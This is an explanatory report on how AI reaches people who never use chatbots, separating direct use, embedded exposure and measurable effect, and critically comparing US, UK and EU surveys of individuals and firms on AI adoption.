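# How AI affects people who do not use chatbots, and how its spread is measured

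## What counts as using AI, and how it reaches people who have no chatbot

In February 2026, 51% of adults in the United States said they never use an AI chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that people open to converse with an AI model. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took the figure from a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 77%. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), by the same researchers, found that chatbots are what most often comes to mind first when Americans think of AI. Whether AI has reached adults who don't use chatbots depends on what counts as AI and on how it can get to people who never asked for it.

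### What the word covers

Artificial intelligence, broadly defined, covers computer systems that do tasks people associate with human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Most AI now uses machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by hand. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code. Other AI ranks, predicts or classifies, and it entered daily life much earlier. Card companies were flagging suspicious payments with neural networks, a machine-learning technique, in the 1990s. In 2006, Netflix offered a $1 million prize for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. Search engines were using machine learning to order their results years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

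Direct use means knowingly opening an AI tool and giving it a task. Embedded AI is part of a product or service that people use for another purpose, such as a search engine or a phone. It is common in homes. About a third of US adults have a smart speaker and about one in five have a doorbell that uses AI, according to the Pew team's main report, *Americans and AI 2026*.

An AI system can be generative, embedded or both. A chatbot is generative, and people open it on purpose, whereas a bank's fraud filter is embedded and generates nothing. An AI summary, the AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its ordinary results, is both. Reading one therefore doesn't count as chatbot use, even though the summary relies on the same kind of model.

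Much disagreement about how many people "use AI" comes from not defining the term. Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, argues that large parts of the population do not use AI at all, defining AI as generative AI accessed through a chat interface. Pew's figures support his claim under that definition. Someone who counts smart speakers and doorbells could reach a different answer about the same households.

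### Four routes to a person without a chatbot

Indirect exposure is the usual term for coming into contact with AI without choosing to, whether or not the person notices. It can happen in four ways.

1. AI sits inside a product the person uses.
2. An organisation, such as a bank, hospital, employer or government office, uses AI to serve the person or to judge them.
3. Someone else uses AI to make what the person reads or buys.
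4. AI changes prices, jobs or infrastructure, and the person lives with the result. Economists call this a spillover, an effect on people who are neither the buyer nor the user.

An invented example shows how people can encounter AI through ordinary products. Joan is 70, lives alone and has never opened a chatbot. Her doorbell camera sends an alert to her phone that a person is at the door, because a model in the camera's software has distinguished the visitor from a cat or a passing car. She then searches for a way to get moss off her patio and reads the AI summary at the top of the results without clicking on anything. She bought the doorbell to see who was calling and opened the search engine to find a web page, and both products had AI built in.

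At eleven the pharmacy declines Joan's card. Her bank scores every payment for fraud risk, and a purchase at a branch she had never visited scored too high. She calls the bank, where an automated voice asks her to describe the problem and routes her call based on her answer. The bank chose both systems, and Joan could avoid them only by changing banks, and perhaps not even then.

After lunch Joan reads about a road closure in a local newsletter, in a piece the editor drafted with a chatbot. She orders a raincoat based on a product description that the seller also produced with a chatbot. Neither the editor nor the seller mentions using one, and no AI system has processed anything about Joan.

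In the evening Joan opens the statement for her retirement account, which holds a fund that tracks the US stock market. Part of the fund's recent growth comes from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers rely on. Nvidia drove more than 15% of the gains in US stocks in 2025, according to the latest report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The fund can also fall because of Nvidia, though Joan has never made a decision about AI.

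If a pollster asked Joan that night whether she ever uses a chatbot, she would correctly say no. If asked whether she had come across AI that day, she might mention the search summary, because the search engine labels it as AI, but miss the rest.

### Use, exposure and effect

Joan did not use AI directly that day, but she was exposed to it a good deal. It is harder to establish how much it affected her. An effect here means a difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened without the AI. Without machine learning, the bank might well have used a cruder rule, such as blocking any large payment at a new location, and the pharmacy would still have declined her card. In that case, she was exposed to AI but it did not change what happened to her. Or the program may have stopped a thief last month and saved her money without her knowing.

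Use, exposure and effect each require a different kind of evidence. Researchers can establish use by asking people or by logging what they do. To establish exposure, they have to find out where the systems run and whom they reach, which the people exposed often cannot tell them. To establish effect, they need a comparison, ideally between similar people, only some of whom used the AI or were exposed to it.

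Epic, an American company that sells electronic medical records, includes in its software an AI tool that gives early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's records software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), but that figure doesn't measure the reach of the sepsis tool, because hospitals decide for themselves whether to run it. In hospitals that do, the tool writes a new risk estimate into each inpatient's record every 20 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Patients don't open the tool or ask for a score.

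Researchers at Michigan then tested how well the estimates identified patients who had sepsis. According to the trade publication HealthITAnalytics, the tool was right 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when the researchers counted only the estimates made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 53%, close to a coin toss, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The researchers suspect that the tool was picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, because a patient's record changes once a doctor starts to order tests and treatment. If so, doctors mostly received the high scores after they had begun to worry.

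So a count of hospitals with the software would have overstated how many patients the tool scored, and a count of scored patients would not have shown whether the scores were useful. Even accurate scores might not have changed patients' care, because doctors might already have been treating the patients the tool flagged, or might have been ignoring its alerts because there were too many. To learn whether the tool saved lives, someone would have to compare deaths, or the time to treatment, among similar patients with and without it. The Michigan study dates from 2024 and covers one tool, so it doesn't show how well medical AI works now. But however good the model is, installing a system, scoring people with it and changing what happens to them still have to be measured separately.

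### From invention to changed habits

Technologies also take time to get from the laboratory into people's lives, and claims about AI's reach often mix up the stages on the way. The best-known account of these stages is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects on society to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, with the large economic effects taking decades.

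They describe a sequence that runs from invention to diffusion. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision to use one of those products, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads. A legal example on the review site Jotwell illustrates the steps: building the next version of a language model is invention, making it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt it in large numbers is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and matched each stage with a suitable kind of measurement.

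| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method or capability | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies turn it into a product | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use it | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
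| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change around it | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

The last column matters most for judging evidence. Narayanan points out that an AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A good benchmark score is evidence that a capability exists, but not that anyone has made a useful product with it or that clients notice a difference.

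People can also be slow to change their habits after a product is released. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), summarizes this as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. That increase is more relevant to people who never seek AI out, because it came from a change in the default.

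Adoption figures depend on what counts as using AI, and they don't show how much time people spend using it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Narayanan's slides give a figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI, but also an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of each assisted hour, that yields a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are now dated. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026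 to 19% in August.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case that diffusion may not be slow. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and more capable systems might overcome the usual obstacles by adapting to each organisation, solving their own deployment problems and learning on the job. Partial automation of mental work could also speed up the automation of the rest. But a better model does not by itself remove the need for regulatory approval, the risk of legal liability or the slow work of reorganising a company.

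Narayanan and Kapoor think the ChatGPT figure proves little, since two months is enough time to attract curious early users but too short for anyone to rebuild their working routines. ChatGPT then took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor do concede that not using AI has become "somewhat of an active choice", because new capabilities now arrive instantly in products people already have, whereas people in the 1990s could put off using the internet until they had bought a computer.

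The deeper disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival forecast *AI 2027*, treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks lie outside the systems, in institutions and laws, where better technical design does not help. They also accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework but said it holds unless and until such a discontinuity occurs.

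Adoption in this sequence depends on a decision by a person or a firm, and people without chatbots, like Joan, decide very little. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in his newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), argues that the uptake of generative AI has so far been entirely ordinary, with most people waiting until a tool's usefulness is obvious. He adds that where managers impose a tool on their staff, the managers are the ones who adopt it. The same is true of customers and patients. When a hospital installs a scoring tool, it adopts the tool on behalf of its patients. Individual caution therefore slows direct use much more than indirect exposure, whose pace depends on banks, software companies and public offices. These can also be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks.

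### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that AI matters well beyond chatbots has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that most people encounter AI in their ordinary lives. The strong version is that AI materially changes the health, income, work or access to services of people who never choose to use it. Joan's day, if it is typical, would be enough to support the weak version but would be almost no evidence for the strong one.

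Sceptics of the weak version attack its definition of AI. If "AI" includes spam filters and thermostats, most people encountered it long before 2022, and the claim is true but not new. If it means generative AI in a chat window, the claim is false for about half of American adults. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, go further and argue that the term has no coherent referent. They are criticising protest that treats "AI" as a single agent, which they think reinforces the companies' hype, but anyone counting how many people AI reaches faces the same difficulty.

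A defender of the weak claim can answer this objection by choosing a narrower definition and checking whether the claim still holds. The obvious choice is generative AI outside chatbots, since six in ten US adults told Pew that they read AI summaries in search results. It would be unfair to change definitions partway, counting every thermostat to show that AI is everywhere and then treating all of it as if it were as important as the newest language models.

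In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that AI is "still a rounding error in everyday life". He had just spent several weeks away from work for his wedding, during which he used AI for search and to make a seating chart. He argues that AI has had few direct effects on family, food, transport and entertainment, whereas the industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, sewing machines and indoor plumbing. But he thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to office and professional work.

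Lambert's evidence covers a few weeks of one man's life, and it tests whether people notice AI, not whether it affects them. An insurer's scoring program can raise a family's premium without anyone mentioning it. He also excludes self-driving cars because they developed separately from language models. That is reasonable, but it leaves out one of the more visible ways AI might affect daily life. Still, the people making the strong claim have to prove it, and unnoticed effects especially need measuring because nobody can report them.

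Measurements of AI's effects have to cover both how many people it affects and how much. If a woman loses her disability payments because an official trusted a faulty risk score, her life has changed materially, even if none of her neighbors' lives have. If AI added a few dollars to every electricity bill, it would affect many more people but might not change anyone's life.

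## Surveys of people: what they say they use and what they do not recognise

Most estimates of how many people use AI come from surveys that ask people about their own habits. The Pew survey that found 51% of US adults never use a chatbot ran from 17 to 23 February 2026. It is especially useful because Pew asked the same people about chatbots, AI summaries and devices in their homes.

The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group that Pew recruits by writing to a random sample of home addresses. Of the 5,854 members it invited to this survey, 87% took part. The overall response rate, which also counts people who turned down the panel or left it, is 3%. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, frequency of internet use and several other traits. It puts the margin of sampling error at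 plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, which doesn't cover differences the weights miss. People who agree to fill in online questionnaires for years may be more at ease with software than others of the same age and education. If so, Pew's figure for chatbot use is slightly too high.

### Who uses chatbots and who owns the devices

Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults use chatbots, including 24% who use one every day and 15% who use one less often than several times a week. The table gives the share of each group that uses a chatbot or owns each device.

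| Group | Chatbot | Smartwatch | Smart speaker | AI doorbell | AI vacuum | AI thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 37% | 35% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 44% | 33% | 18% | 9% | 7% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 44% | 41% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 35% | 36% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| Lower income | 41% | 31% | 27% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
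| Middle income | 49% | 39% | 37% | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| Upper income | 66% | 47% | 46% | 28% | 23% | 22% |

Chatbot use falls steeply with age. Ownership of AI household devices, which unlike chatbots are not free to try, depends much more on income than on age. People over 65 are about as likely as people under 30 to have an AI vacuum or thermostat, but upper-income adults are about three times as likely as lower-income adults to have one. (For a household of three, Pew's upper tier starts at about $155,600 a year and its lower tier ends at about $51,900.)

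The device figures measure different things. For doorbells, vacuums and thermostats, Pew first asked whether people had one at home. It then described what an AI version does, such as recognising a package at the door, and asked whether theirs was that kind. For smart speakers and smartwatches, it asked only about ownership and did not mention AI. The 37% with a smartwatch may therefore include people who use it only to tell the time.

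Pew also changed its chatbot question between 2024 and 2026. In August 2024 it asked only adults who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one, and it counted the 28% who had heard nothing as non-users. On that basis, 33% of all adults had used a chatbot. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back could truthfully have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026. The new wording should therefore have lowered the total, so the rise from 33% to 49% probably understates the growth. Asking everyone may have raised the 2026 figure slightly by including people who use a chatbot inside another app without knowing the word for it.

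Six in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Concern about personal information was a major reason for 54%, and distrust of the answers for 45%. Not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for 29% and a minor one for another 26%. Only 3% gave fear of what others would think as a major reason. Most (67%) said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 5% said they were very or extremely likely to. These reasons are about chatbots, so a person who avoids ChatGPT over privacy may still read an AI summary at the top of a search page.

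### How many non-users read AI summaries

Pew asked everyone whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty per cent said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so even if all of them read the summaries, another 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot. That minimum is about 22% of non-users, who make up 51% of adults.

The true share of non-users who read the summaries is probably a good deal higher than the minimum, because some chatbot users surely skip them. If 80% of chatbot users read the summaries, they would make up about 39% of adults, leaving 21% who read summaries without using a chatbot, or about four in ten non-users. If chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to read the summaries, the share among non-users would be 60%. It is unlikely to be higher than that, since older people are less likely both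 to use chatbots and to read summaries. Sampling error could lower the minimum. If Pew's two figures were each off by 1.6 points in the direction that lowers it, at least 8% of adults would still read summaries without using a chatbot, or about 16% of non-users.

A table that splits the answers on summaries by chatbot use would replace this range with one number. Gottfried and colleagues break chatbot use down by age, income, sex, race and party, but they do not publish this table. Pew has both answers from every respondent, so anyone with the raw data could produce it.

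In the February survey, 66% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week. Even if that group includes every chatbot user, it must also include at least a third of the non-users, or 17% of all adults. These people recognise AI somewhere in their lives although they never use a chatbot.

The other comparison uses Pew Research Center's (2025) analysis of the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online, but few understand it*, 58% of them encountered an AI summary and 13% visited an AI tool such as ChatGPT, so at least 45% encountered a summary without visiting a tool. But web records can miss chatbots that people open as phone apps, and people may not have read the summaries they encountered.

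The difference between seeing and reading AI summaries explains much of the variation among polls about them. Morning Consult (2025), a US polling company, asked what people typically do when they look something up. Verasight, another pollster, asked how often they had seen a summary in the past seven days. Pew used a different wording six months before its 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*).

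| Pollster | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | May 2025 | Referring to a summary in a typical search | 58% |
| Verasight | July 2025 | Seeing one in the past seven days | 79% |
| Pew | August 2025 | Coming across them at least sometimes | 65% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Ever reading them | 60% |

Pew's two results do not show a decline, because the August question was about coming across summaries and the other was about reading them. People can scroll past a summary, and Google decides how often they come across one. The minimum of 11% uses the reading question, which is stricter. The same calculation with the August question would give at least 16%, if chatbot use had been the same then.

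People who read AI summaries do not necessarily rely on them. Among people who had come across the summaries, 53% told Pew Research Center that they had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. One in five found the summaries extremely or very useful.

### Using AI without recognising it

The best-known evidence that people use AI without knowing it comes from a survey by Gallup, a polling company, and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. They surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults online between 26 November and 4 December 2024. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that the pollsters first asked people whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure.

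The pollsters also asked about six kinds of product: virtual assistants such as Alexa or Siri, navigation apps, weather apps or websites, social media, streaming services and online shops. Almost everyone (99%) had used at least one of them in the past week, and 83% had used at least four. Among the people who said they had not used an AI-enabled product, half had used five or six of these, and another 37% had used three or four. Gallup added together the people who said no and those who weren't sure, and concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it.

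Gallup's 99% figure follows almost entirely from which products it counted as AI. Weather services were used by 87% of adults, streaming by 83%, online shops by 82%, and social media and navigation by 81% each, so a survey that counts all of these will find that nearly every adult uses AI. Gallup defined AI as computer systems able to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator.

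Gallup also asked whether people had used the product, without checking whether any AI feature ran. A shopper who buys printer ink online may have seen results that a machine-learning system ranked, or may have gone straight to a saved order. A weather app can still show a forecast from simulations of the atmosphere, which forecasters used for decades before they began to use machine learning. The people who answered no may have known exactly what they were using and had a narrower idea of AI than Gallup did.

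Virtual assistants are the strongest example of AI use on the list, because they depend on machine learning to recognise speech and people have to speak to them. Half of all adults had used one that week, including 71% of those who said they had used AI, 35% of those who said they had not and 47% of those who weren't sure. Multiplying the last two shares by the sizes of their groups shows that about 24% of all adults had used a virtual assistant without saying that they had used AI. This gap in recognition is less than half the size of the one in Gallup's headline.

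A poll for the phone maker Samsung counted an even looser list of features as AI. Talker Research, which runs surveys for companies, questioned 2,000 US adults online from 25 November to 2 December, at least 20% of them Samsung phone users. Samsung's *AI is Already Revolutionizing the Mobile Phone Experience* (2026) announced that 90% of Americans use AI on their phones but only 38% realise it. The features it counted included weather alerts (42%), call screening (35%), autocorrect (34%), voice assistants (26%) and automatic screen brightness (25%).

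Early smartphones adjusted their brightness with a light sensor and a fixed rule. Some newer phones also learn from the user's own adjustments, which is a simple form of machine learning, but a person can't tell which method a phone uses by looking at the screen. Because the list included brightness and autocorrect, a figure near 90% was to be expected. Samsung also had a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement, the company says that many people who wonder whether they need an AI phone are probably using AI already, and it promotes its own Galaxy AI features. The two published accounts also give different figures for the share of people who reported using common AI tools daily when shown a list, with 86% in Talker Research's account and 84% in Samsung's.

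BGR's *Your Smartphone Uses AI Way More Than You Think* accepts that the poll's numbers may be right but objects that most of these features work in the background and differ from the generative tools people usually mean by AI. *Samsung*, on the technology news site Thurrott, defends the poll. It argues that people underrate AI on phones because it consists of hundreds of small features, none of them outstanding, but that it can still be valuable.

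The best defence of both polls is that people cannot report AI they cannot see. People don't notice a spam filter that works well, so a survey that relied only on their own sense of using AI would miss most embedded AI. This is a good reason to distrust Gallup's 36% as a measure of exposure, but it gives little support to the 99%, because the pollsters couldn't see the AI either and inferred it from the kind of product.

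The objection that AI reaches nearly everyone only under a loose definition therefore holds for the 99% and 90% figures. It does not apply to the finding that at least 11% of US adults read AI summaries and use no chatbot. That figure is much smaller, but it does not depend on whether weather apps count as AI.

### Surveys outside the United States

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, first asked about generative AI in 2025, in its annual survey of how households and individuals use technology. National statistical offices questioned around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74, in person, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data (2026). They asked whether people had used generative AI tools in the last three months to create content such as text, images, code or videos, and their examples included ChatGPT, Copilot and Midjourney. Eurostat reports that 33% had.

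The share of people who used generative AI tools in 2025 ranged from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark, according to the statistics office's news release, carried in BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*. Across the EU, 25.1% of people used the tools for personal purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education. Euronews (2026) found in the same data that in 22 countries use was highest among people in the highest-income households, but in Belgium and Slovakia it was highest among people in the poorest.

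In one of two recent UK surveys, the government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) collected answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It wrote to random addresses and sent paper questionnaires to some households, including those where it expected everyone to be 65 or over, so the survey also reached people who do not go online. About one in five adults at the sampled addresses responded. Of all adults, 59% said they had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share was at least 75% in every age group under 45, 18% at ages 75 to 84 and 8% at 85 and over. It was 75% among people with a degree and 19% among people with no qualifications.

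DSIT handled definitions more carefully than Gallup did. It asked separately about five kinds of AI:

- Tools that write or speak in response to requests, such as ChatGPT (56%)
- Voice-operated digital assistants (54%)
- Tools that create or edit images, video or music (32%)
- Workplace systems that act on their own (19%)
- Robotic devices, such as robot vacuums and driving features in cars (14%)

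The survey did not count people as users of generative AI if they had used only digital assistants or robotic devices. Keeping these groups separate lets readers see how much the definition matters. Among non-users who answered online, the most common reason for not using AI was a preference for doing things without it (44%), while 33% cited worries about privacy or security and 32% felt they did not know enough about AI to use it.

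The other British survey, by the communications regulator Ofcom, covered 7,533 people in the autumn of 2025. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of adults use AI tools such as ChatGPT. The figure was 31% a year earlier, but Ofcom changed its method and treats the trend as only indicative. Ofcom also found that 75% of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026), a news report that reproduces the regulator's key findings.

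These figures allow a rough British version of the American calculation. DSIT found that about 95% of adults had used the internet in the last three months, so the 75% of online adults who read AI summaries are about 71% of all adults. Even if all of the 54% of adults who use AI tools read these summaries, at least 17% of adults read them without using an AI tool, which is more than a third of the people who use none. This estimate combines two surveys with different samples, so it could easily be off by a few points, but it is higher than the American minimum.

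The headline shares for the EU (33%), the UK (59%) and the US (49%) are not comparable enough to rank. Eurostat left out people over 74, who use AI least, which raises its figure. But it asked about creating content, so someone who had only asked a chatbot a factual question might reasonably have said no. The Eurostat and DSIT surveys covered the past three months, whereas Pew asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot. DSIT's 59% includes workplace systems and image tools, so its 56% for tools like ChatGPT is more comparable to Pew's figure. The surveys also took place at different times, while use was growing fast.

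National surveys of this kind are scarce for lower-income countries. The nearest substitute is the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's research across many countries, which concentrates on news. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that a small but growing share of people get news from chatbots. Asia, Africa and Latin America are driving the growth, according to PPC Land's *News sites are dying*, while the UK and the US had no increase over the past year. Only 1% of respondents worldwide called chatbots their main source of news. News is a minor use of chatbots even in the United States, where 13% of adults get news from them, so these results can't show how many people in Kenya or Peru use no chatbot, let alone how many of those people encounter AI in other ways.

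### What people can report about themselves

People report deliberate acts fairly well, since someone who opens ChatGPT or buys a smart speaker generally knows it. Surveys are also the only practical way to learn why others choose not to. Surveys of workers about AI on the job also depend on self-reports.

How often people use AI is harder to measure with surveys. Pew asks people for "just your impression" of how often they interact with AI. In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 28% said several times a day or more. The figure was 22% in February 2024, although many more people had tried a chatbot by then, and 36% in February 2026. The dip may be partly noise, or it may be partly because people who once thought of recommendations or voice assistants when asked about AI had begun to think of chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that when Pew asked in 2026 what first came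 to mind as AI, 29% named chatbots and 3% named search engines. Software logs are a better source than memory for the number of minutes or sessions.

Answers about AI also depend on how much people know about it. In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, a Pew Research Center study, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) asked US adults to identify AI in six everyday uses, including customer service chatbots and product recommendations based on past purchases. Only three in ten got all six right, although at least half were aware of the common uses. Awareness rose with education and income, and adults who were more aware were also more likely to report frequent interaction with AI.

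Some of that difference is probably real, since people with higher incomes own more AI devices. But some of it must come from differences in how well people recognise AI. Gallup's 36% followed the same pattern, as 47% of people with degrees said they had used AI that week, compared with 31% of people without. If less-educated people encounter as much AI as others but recognise less of it, surveys will understate their exposure the most. They may also have the most at stake when a landlord or a benefits office uses a risk score.

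Better questions can narrow the recognition gap. Pew described what an AI doorbell does, which gave people something concrete to check, and only 4% of doorbell owners were unsure whether theirs used AI. But no wording can help people report systems they have no way of noticing in daily life. Patients in a hospital that runs Epic's sepsis tool could answer every question in Pew's survey honestly without revealing that the software was scoring them.

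## Surveys of firms and workers: adoption by sector

Surveys of organisations are another way to measure how far AI reaches people who do not use chatbots, since one organisation's decision to use AI can expose everyone it serves. A hospital should know that it has installed software to score patients, even if the patients do not, and the same is true of banks, shops and employers.

Surveys of firms measure this kind of exposure only roughly. An insurer that scores claims with AI and a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot both count as users, although only the insurer uses AI to judge people. (Regulators who question insurers directly get a fuller account of that industry.) The surveys also count firms or employees, not customers. If a country's only two banks used AI and its thousand cafés did not, almost no firms would be users, but almost every adult would be a customer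 of one that was.

### The Census Bureau's question

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, describes its design. The Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses a year, splits it into groups of 200,000 and surveys each group every 12 weeks. In late 2025 about 20,000 businesses, or one in ten of those asked, answered each round. The survey leaves out farms, government offices and businesses without employees.

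From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, with examples including machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. The Bureau kept the wording narrow to capture substantial use rather than "simple tasks like drafting emails", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). On that wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes Claude.

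A furniture maker that used AI only to write its catalogue and answer customers could correctly have answered no to the Bureau's old question, which asked about AI used in production. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions" and kept the two-week period. The last survey with the old wording found that 10% of firms used AI, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). The new wording gave about 17%. The increase came from firms reporting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had not covered, rather than from rapid adoption within a few weeks.

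The jump varied by sector. Allen calculates that the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies an increase from about 5% to about 12%. The rate for professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, from about 23% to about 33%. A law firm sells the documents that AI helps to write, so the old question already covered much of its AI use. It covered less of manufacturers' use because they used AI more often in the office than on the production line.

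The Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* proposed interviews with businesses to test a new set of AI questions, partly because of concerns about generative AI and about uses of AI beyond production. In such interviews, researchers ask people how they understand a draft question before sending it to thousands of others.

Firms, like individuals, can fail to recognise embedded AI. EIG (2026), a US policy institute, warns that workers may not know that specialised software they use contains machine learning. For example, a dentist whose booking system predicts which patients will miss appointments and double-books those slots may tell the Bureau in good faith that the practice doesn't use AI. The booking system matters more to patients than whether the dentist writes letters with ChatGPT, but the dentist will more easily remember the letters when answering the survey.

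The form lets people answer "do not know", and 10% to 11% did so in late 2025. Allen takes this as a sign that most people who lack the information admit it. A manager who is unsure what the IT department has bought can choose that answer, but the dentist has no reason to be unsure and so is unlikely to choose it.

### The comparison with Europe

Eurostat also coordinates a survey in 32 countries of firms with at least ten employees. It lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates language, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose, rather than asking one general question. The 2025 survey added a category for generating images, video and audio, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

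*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Alexander Bick and four co-authors and published by the St. Louis Fed, uses the European data to estimate what a broader survey question would find in the United States. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and 21% for production. About 4% of all EU firms used AI in production, and the share using it for any purpose is on average five times as large, which would put it at around 20%.

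In early 2025 about 7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. Bick and his co-authors applied the European relationship between use in production and use for any purpose, and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. By October the production figure had reached 10%, from which the same method predicts 45.4% for any purpose. The rate measured with the reworded question was 17%, only about a fifth of the way from 10% to 45.4%.

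Bick and his co-authors checked whether the gap arose because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, but removing those firms from the US data made little difference. They suspect that Eurostat's list of technologies helps respondents remember what they use, and note that the Census Bureau found higher rates when its extra questionnaires covered more technologies or more business functions. They do not estimate how much of the gap this explains, so most of it remains unexplained.

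The prediction could also be too high. It assumes that American firms with AI in production have as many other uses for it as European ones, and that managers in both places understood "production" the same way. If American businesses counted more of their work as "producing goods or services", 7% was too high a starting point. The rewording is much firmer evidence, because the Bureau put both versions to the same kind of sample within a few weeks. It shows that the old question missed many firms, but not that a third of American firms were using AI.

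### Why estimates ran from 18% to 78%

Allen compared three US surveys from the end of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey asks adults aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, surveys senior executives.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December | About 20,000 businesses a round | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
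| Real-Time Population Survey, November | 5,000 to 6,000 adults | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | 1,032 executives | Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | The same executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |

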